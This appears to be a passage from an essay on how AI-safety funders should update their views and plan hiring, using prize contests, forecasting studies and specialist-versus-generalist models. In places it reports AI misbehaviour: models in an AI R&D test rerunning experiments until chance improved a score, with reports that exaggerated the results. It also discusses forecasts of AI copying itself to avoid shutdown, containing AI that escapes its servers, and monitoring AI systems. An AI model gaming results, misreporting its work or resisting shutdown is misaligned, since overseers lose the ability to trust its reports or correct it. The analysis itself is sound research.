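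| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

There were also prizes of $200,000 for a new standard reference or critique, and at least six smaller awards. Entrants might doubt that a funder would admit to having wasted tens of millions of dollars, so a panel of superforecasters could recommend prizes that the judges had refused.

Entrants had three months, but FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraging people to instead enter a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. As a result, nobody found out whether prizes this large can change a funder's mind.

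The thresholds are still a useful example, because few funders have published how far a credence would have to move before it clearly affected their grants. But Michael Dickens pointed out in the comments that the announcement had raised the possibility that the Future Fund was studying the wrong aspects of AI, yet an entry that proved this couldn't win a main prize. Beckstead replied that the team had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

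Another commenter, Noah Scales, wanted to write about catastrophe from concentrated power. The announcement named this as one of two formidable new problems, but offered no large prize for changing its probability. If the $10 million fund made the same choice, it would learn only whether A's model is right. When *p* is 0.4, that is worth 7 units, while learning which risk model is right is worth 10. The other 3 units come from the chance of discovering that C's model is right.

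Dickens also thought it would be easier to change the Future Fund's mind about how tractable the problem was. Moving the 15% to 1.5% would be very hard, but persuading the fund that solving alignment would cost ten times as much as it had thought seemed much more feasible, and would also reduce the cost-effectiveness of AI work tenfold.

Nuño Sempere objected to the thresholds because two entries might each move Beckstead halfway to one, leaving it unclear who would be paid. Entrants with evidence on both sides also had a reason to present only the evidence that pushed towards a threshold. Sempere proposed paying in proportion to how far each entry moved the credence.

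Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as an update that reaches it. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to short and long timelines, has logarithmic returns, and splits its money equally between them. If its credence in short timelines rises to 51%, it moves 1% of its budget, and that money does slightly more good than before. If its credence rises to 60%, it moves ten times as much money and gains about ten times as much per dollar moved, so the larger update is worth about 100 times as much.

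That is the value to the funder, judged by its new credence. Lukas Finnveden added that the value is different for someone who already thinks 60% is right. In this example, that person should value moving the funder from 50% to 51% about 18 times as much as moving it from 59% to 60%, because the first dollars the funder moves are the most badly misplaced. Critics can therefore have good reason to argue for small changes that a funder wouldn't pay much for.

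Some potential entrants doubted that the Future Fund would listen. The blogger nostalgebraist noted that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review the reports behind these credences. Two of the three economists who reviewed the final version of a report on explosive growth thought such growth was very unlikely, and one put its probability at about zero. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, answered that he had published a reply to every review and that the reviewers had also praised parts of the work. Several people also said they couldn't write a persuasive entry without knowing which of Beckstead's beliefs his numbers depended on.

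Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its smaller contest in 2023 and awarded six prizes totalling $225,000 (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Most of the other winners argued that particular dangers were less likely than people feared. Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

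There is no public evidence that the contest changed any grants. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had updated, an organiser replied that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views very much. The judges' initial credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. A funder whose staff disagree this much might learn more by having them explain their numbers to each other before it pays outsiders.

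Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for a 2022 existential risk tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants in December 2022 for the institute's later research, so those grants can't have resulted from the contest.

Even a contest with little effect can be worth its cost. If the essays made one year of AI spending at Coefficient Giving's 2025 level 0.1% more effective, the gain would be worth about $351,000. That is more than the prizes cost, though the judges' time would add to the total cost.

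### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

A funder can also ask which future events would tell it most, then watch for them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find such events for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The study, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had five steps:

1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change the estimate substantially and were at least 10% likely.
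2. A team of writers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used the results to shorten the list.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated the chance of a "yes", and the probability of extinction if the answer was "yes".
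5. Most of them did the same for popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

The researchers scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer was expected to remove. A question whose answer would remove all of it would score 100%. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

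The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The top 2030 question for both superforecasters and a separate group of worried experts was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

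The ninefold result is encouraging, but only seven or eight superforecasters answered each question. Their average probability of extinction was only about 0.25%, and a single strong opinion could determine a question's rank. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the rankings. The comparison also favours the new method, because people who write questions for forecasting websites usually aren't trying to predict extinction. The process was expensive, so the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

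For the experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 were much more informative (an average score of 5.9%) than questions about 2030 (0.6%). A funder that has to decide this decade must do so without most of that information.

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief rather than gains from better choices. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the $10 million fund has a *p* of 0.8, and the answer to some question will move it to 0.6 or 1 with equal probability. That answer removes about a third of the fund's uncertainty about the premise, but A is the best choice in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing. If *p* is 0.35 and an answer will move it to 0.3 or 0.4, the answer removes less than 1% of the uncertainty, but it is worth 0.5 units because the fund would switch to B at 0.3. A funder who takes questions from a forecasting study should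 first check which answers would change a grant.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute also brought together people who disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to understand their disagreement and find evidence that could resolve it. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

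The two groups' views hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worried group's drop had little to do with the debate. Three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

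Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also seem to have largely agreed that powerful AI will arrive, as both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what follows. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a funder undecided between the two groups, more research on whether powerful AI arrives this century would be almost useless.

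One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, reducing it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. Questions about near-term economic growth and many much-discussed AI capabilities were even less informative. The most informative questions for the worried group tended to concern alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to concern lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power harmfully, so evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

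Expected changes in credence are small partly because the average of someone's possible future credences has to equal their present one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. Events could still surprise the sceptics greatly, but they can't consistently think that's likely.

Such disagreements may also matter less for policy than they seem. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance. A government that agreed would gain nothing from narrowing the estimate within that range.

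This outcome isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Participants often came away with a better idea of when each theory applies. Knowing this could help a funder choose between risk models even if nobody's overall estimate changed.

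*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes forecasts on important questions for usually omitting the reasoning behind them. It ranks this collaboration best among the examples it reviews, because the researchers listed specific points of disagreement and measured how much each one explained. Reasons matter to the $10 million fund because a probability of catastrophe alone doesn't show how much of it comes from A's mechanism and how much from C's.

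The researchers hope that the questions due by 2030 will show whether experts or superforecasters forecast AI better, but the 2022 tournament suggests that they may do little to settle this. On 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

People can explain away almost any single event after it happens, so a fund should write down beforehand what would make it reconsider, and which decision it would reopen. The fund might choose these triggers:

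| Event | Credence it should change | Decision to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| The leading AI companies lose 80% of their value | The broad premise | How much A and C get compared with B |
| An independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | A's risk model | How to divide money between A and C |
| AI systems keep 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election | C's risk model | How to divide money between A and C |
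| Two years of theoretical work produce no method that anyone can test | A's skill assumption | Which researchers A should support |

When a trigger occurs, the fund should redo its calculation rather than adopt a result fixed in advance. For example, if the evaluator's finding came much earlier than expected, it might raise the fund's confidence in the broad premise as well as in A's risk model. The fund should also record what it would conclude if an event had not happened by a certain date. The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration would become less worried if AI still lacked those dangerous abilities in 2030.

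The last row needs particular care because, as Steinhardt points out, a failed experiment usually rules out only one of many ways of carrying out an idea. He recommends asking why it failed. If a theory project produced nothing because its leader left, the fund has learned very little about whether theorists can help. If it failed because the theory can't describe the systems companies are building, similar projects will probably fail too.

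Changing course also sets work back, because grantees lose staff, half-finished work is wasted, and a new team takes time to become useful. Suppose that the fund loses 5 units whenever it switches between A and B, and that it plans two years ahead. If *p* falls to 0.3, A is worth 9 a year and B 10, so two years of B would yield only 2 units more than two years of A. A fund supporting A should therefore switch only if *p* falls below 0.25, and a fund supporting B should switch only if *p* rises above about 0.42.

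A range like this keeps a fund from reacting to every change in mood. A fund that had switched with each recent swing in expectations of AGI would have paid the switching cost twice. The range is narrower for a fund that plans further ahead. Over five years, leaving A is worth the same switching cost when *p* falls below 0.3. But if *p* is likely to change again soon, waiting has some extra value, because a later forecast might make the switch unnecessary.

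The fund should also watch for the justification drift that Garfinkel warned about, in which it keeps the same conclusion while its reasons change. To guard against this, it can keep a dated record of why it chose each project. When one of those reasons fails, the fund can work out what it would choose without that reason before looking for a new one.

For example, suppose the fund has a *p* of 0.4, is paying for A, and learns that A's risk model is wrong. This raises the conditional credence of C's model from 0.1 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, but C is then worth only 5.7 units, while B is worth 10. It would be justification drift for the fund to move to C anyway so that it could keep its staff, contacts and general belief that advanced AI is the most important thing to work on. If *p* were 0.8, C would be worth 11.4, and the fund would be right to keep working on transformative AI, though for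 a different reason.

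## Hiring and training when the needed skills are uncertain

Hiring and training commit a fund for longer than most grants do, because much of what people learn while working on misaligned AI (Project A) may be useless against cyberattacks or coups. These decisions also usually depend on the least certain assumption in the fund's reasoning.

### What a skill assumption takes for granted

Suppose the fund hires mathematicians to develop a theory of how AI systems learn, hoping to prevent a takeover. This works only if the broad premise is true, A's risk model is right and the theory leads to safer systems. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each conditional on the ones before, the chance of all three is 0.06.

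Some skills are safer to hire and train for because they help against several dangers. A skill that helps against both A's and C's dangers is useful if either risk model is right, which has a conditional credence of 0.4. If it also helps with B's cyber-defence work, it is useful in every row of the fund's table.

| Field | Tied to one risk model | Useful for several |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Theory of how AI systems acquire hidden goals | Running and interpreting experiments on large models |
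| Policy | Legal limits on a government's use of AI against its own citizens | Knowing how agencies write and enforce rules |
| Security | Containing an AI that tries to escape its developer's servers | Protecting servers from any intruder |

Most people have some skills of both kinds, and a job title doesn't show the mix. A lawyer who spends three years on a single bill to prevent coups also learns how a legislature works.

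### A specialist or a generalist

A hypothetical research group can afford one more person. A specialist does 10 units of good a year if the group's risk model holds and 1 if it doesn't. A generalist does 6 either way. If *q* is the group's credence that the model holds, the specialist's expected good is 10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*, units a year. This exceeds the generalist's 6 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

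The fund's conditional credence in A's model is 0.3, so a specialist is worth 3.7. The fund should hire the generalist, even though it thinks A's model is three times as likely as C's.

The right value of *q* depends on what the two people could do if the broad premise were false. If neither could do any good, the probability of the premise cancels, as it did between A and C, and *q* is 0.3. If the generalist could move to cyber defence and still do 6 units of good, *q* is the probability that the premise and the risk model are both true, which is only 0.12 when *p* is 0.4.

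The skill assumption lowers *q* further. A group might have a credence of 0.8 in its risk model and 0.6 that its chosen speciality is the one that helps. The product is 0.48, so even this fairly confident group should hire the generalist. If the group were equally confident in the premise, the risk model and the speciality, it would need a credence of about 0.82 in each for the product to reach 5/9.

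The choice depends on the payoffs as much as on the credences, and people usually guess both. If the right specialist would do 20 units of good, the threshold falls to 5/19, or about 0.26, so the fund, with its credence of 0.3, would do better to choose the specialist.

### Retraining, training time and deadlines

Suppose the job lasts two years and the group learns after one year whether its risk model holds. Without retraining, the specialist does 20 units of good if the model holds and 2 if it doesn't, and the generalist does 12 either way, so the threshold is still 5/9. Now suppose the specialist can retrain as a generalist after the first year, and retraining reduces the good done in the second year by 2 units. If the model fails, the specialist then does 1 unit in the first year and 4 in the second. The threshold falls to 7/15 because the total when the model fails is now 5 units instead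 of 2. If retraining takes away 5 units or more, it isn't worth doing and the threshold goes back to 5/9.

A generalist might also retrain as a specialist once the answer is known. That raises the threshold, because the group can wait before it specialises.

| Who can retrain after a year, at a cost of 2 | The specialist is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.56 |
| Only the specialist | 0.47 |
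| Only the generalist | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.54 |

Often the group can't find a specialist and has to train one. Training leaves only a fraction *f* of the remaining time for research, so the specialist is better only if *f* × (1 + 9*q*) is above 6. The next table assumes six months of training, a generalist who can start at once, and no later retraining.

| Time until the work must be finished | Share left after training | Training a specialist is better if *q* is above |
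|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 0.63 |
| 2 years | 75% | 0.78 |
| 18 months | 67% | 0.89 |
| 15 months or less | 60% or less | never |

Specialist training is a mistake, even for someone certain of the risk model, if it takes more than 40% of the time left. Only the training a specialist needs beyond what a generalist needs counts toward that 40%. If the generalist also needs six months to learn the field, the confidence threshold returns to 5/9.

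Evidence of faster AI progress, such as METR's finding that models can complete increasingly long tasks, weakens the case for training specialists, even if it strengthens the case for AI work as a whole.

Training may have become quicker. Kairos (2026), which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. In the example, this reduces the shortest deadline at which training could be worthwhile from 2.5 to 7.5 years down to one to two years. But Kairos attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency and leaving university or well-paid jobs sooner, so they may be starting work earlier without learning any faster. The estimate also covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top tenth in its largest research programme.

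### What employers say they lack

In early 2024 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects. Small research organisations and safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted Iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers.

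Few organisations wanted more Connectors, because most small ones already existed to pursue one founder's ideas. Amplifiers could often move in from other fields, while Iterators might need six months or more of extra training. Connectors could almost never make the move, because the best preparation for thinking about AI safety was years of thinking about it.

By late 2025 the emphasis had moved to senior people who could supervise others. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that this was the main shortage in technical organisations. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. Because these forecasts of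 demand have no track record, funders should be wary of training people to meet them.

Surveys of a wider range of jobs suggest a need for skills outside pure research. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations reported trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. One to three years of policy experience was often enough. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the shortage of generalists had become larger than the shortage of researchers. Kairos has since raised $50 million, partly to train generalists, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 80,000 Hours survey supports the same view.

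Employers also want people who need little help. According to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the hardest people to find were those who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count excludes the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs.

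AI safety has no general shortage of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with experienced professionals and people who hire in the field, mentions 670 applications for a single job. Yet posts stay empty for months, and some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. But if two years remain and the perfect candidate would take eight months to find, a candidate available now who would do more than two-thirds as much good per year is the better choice, unless they would do harm or take up a lot of a senior colleague's time.

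Employers may also overlook skills they say they need. MATS Research identified direct government experience as the main gap in policy work. Yet in a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public health specialist who had spent most of a 20-year career in American government wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for the field.

These surveys can't confirm assumptions about which skills are needed, because they show which people employers can't find for their existing plans, and those plans may rest on the wrong risk model. A funder that shares an organisation's risk model can use that organisation's list of needs directly, but a funder that doubts the model should give more weight to skills that organisations with different models all want, such as management and policy experience.

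### Which research skills AI makes less scarce

AI has recently become much better at deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

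Each model's score is the computing time an expert needs to reach a certain result, divided by the computing time the model needs. If an expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Scores for the leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts'.

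The test gave every model a problem and a reliable way to measure progress, which real research often lacks. In a version of four tasks that hid the scoring method, two models' scores fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The people who made the strongest attempts were also better at telling real improvements from luck, because they measured early how much results varied between identical runs.

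Jaffe and Sherburn counted none of the models' ideas as inventions, either in the 540 final submissions they classified or in about 1,600 other experiments. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours of computing may be too little for inventing anything, so these results are weak evidence that people are more original than models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder test by Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports exaggerated the results. Two newer models, which had probably seen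 the human method in training, still fell short of it.

The results are compatible. TasteVal tested newer models on narrower problems and was designed to make cheating difficult. Epoch AI has so far compared models with only one human method, and its next test could have a different result. Together, the results suggest that a person whose main skill is choosing the next experiment on a well-measured problem will soon be easy to replace. The skills of choosing the problem and checking whether an apparent success is real look safer for now.

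MATS Research reached a similar conclusion about programming. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it. Several of its interviewees wanted people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems, but employers may struggle to recognise it and may partly be hiring people who share their opinions. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic and its collaborators asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. Although they looked for pairs on which people agreed, they estimated that a researcher would match the benchmark's answer only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

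### Training people, hiring generalists or paying for AI labour

The case for training specialists now is that some expertise takes years to acquire and can't be bought later. If the interviewees in 2025 were right, Connectors will be most valuable when few people have had time to become Connectors. A field that stops training junior researchers will also eventually lack senior ones to supervise newcomers. The case against is that training takes senior researchers' time today, and that AI may take over junior technical jobs before the trainees are ready for senior ones. The organisations MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

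Hiring for general ability avoids much of this risk, and at least one leading AI company is trying it with researchers. Anthropic (2026) opened paid placements of six weeks to six months for professors, founders and senior engineers, with no machine-learning background required. It reasons that the most important skills are now framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are already good at both. This conflicts with the 2024 view that Connectors have to come from inside AI safety. The placements won't settle the disagreement quickly, because participants start with problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

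Transferable skills also make it easier for people to leave safety work. A reader of Kairos's announcement worried that some trainees would end up making AI more capable, bringing the danger closer. Another replied that so few people work on safety that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile. That seems plausible for a funder worried about coups (Project C) or cyberattacks (Project B), but less so for one who thinks the main problem is a shortage of time.

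*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes spending far more on computing power and AI labour. A group might first receive $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. If it showed that spending more produced more safety by an agreed measure, it would receive $14 million, and then $108 million. The funder would risk $5 million before deciding whether to spend the other $122 million. The proposal favours monitoring AI systems and automatically searching for dangerous behaviour, because progress in these areas is fairly easy to measure. Apollo Research is building a product based on monitoring, so it could benefit from such grants.

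In the hiring example, AI labour resembles a generalist who can retrain with almost no effort, since a group can point the same model at a different danger the next day. This appeals to a fund that doubts its risk model. But the proposal concedes that current models are bad at conceptual research, and that groups might improve the agreed measure without making anyone safer. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* likewise expects AI to help with monitoring and testing well before it can help work out what the threats are. A fund that relies on AI labour can therefore change direction easily, but it still needs people to decide which dangers to work on.

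A group that spends heavily on AI labour also needs people to check the results. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by a human expert cost $9,123. Adding eight hours of checking at the experts' rate of $119 an hour would bring the cost of the model's attempt to $1,234, about a seventh of the human cost. More than three-quarters of that $1,234 would pay for checking. If the group doesn't hire people who can catch inflated results, it is likely to end up with many results it can't use.

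### One person and a whole field

The best hire for a single post can differ from the best mix for a whole field. Imagine five equally likely dangers, exactly one of which is real. A specialist is worth 10 if their danger is real and 1 if it isn't, for an expected value of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A generalist is worth 6, so a group with one post should hire a generalist. But each additional generalist is less useful, because much of their work is helping other people. If the first is worth 6, the second 5, the third 4 and so on, the fifth is worth only 2, less than a specialist. A field of ten people should then have four generalists and six specialists, spread across the five dangers.

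The field needs specialists because it runs out of useful work for generalists, and because a few experts in each danger could train others once the real one became clear. Having a specialist in every danger also guarantees that someone is working on the real one, but that alone doesn't justify the arrangement, because ten generalists would still do more good on average if every generalist were worth 6.

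A person choosing a career can fill only one post, but already has particular skills. Someone who has spent ten years on computer security needs none of the training that counts against specialists in the tables. The good a person adds by taking a job also depends on who would otherwise do it. If a job attracts 670 applicants and the second-best would do 5.5 units of good, hiring someone who would do 6 adds only 0.5. Someone entering an unpopular speciality worth 2.8 units could add the full 2.8 if nobody else would have entered it.

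In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered by four training programmes to see which kinds of research the field is prioritising. A funder could compare the number of projects of each kind with its own estimate of how likely each danger is, then pay for training in the specialities that have too few people.
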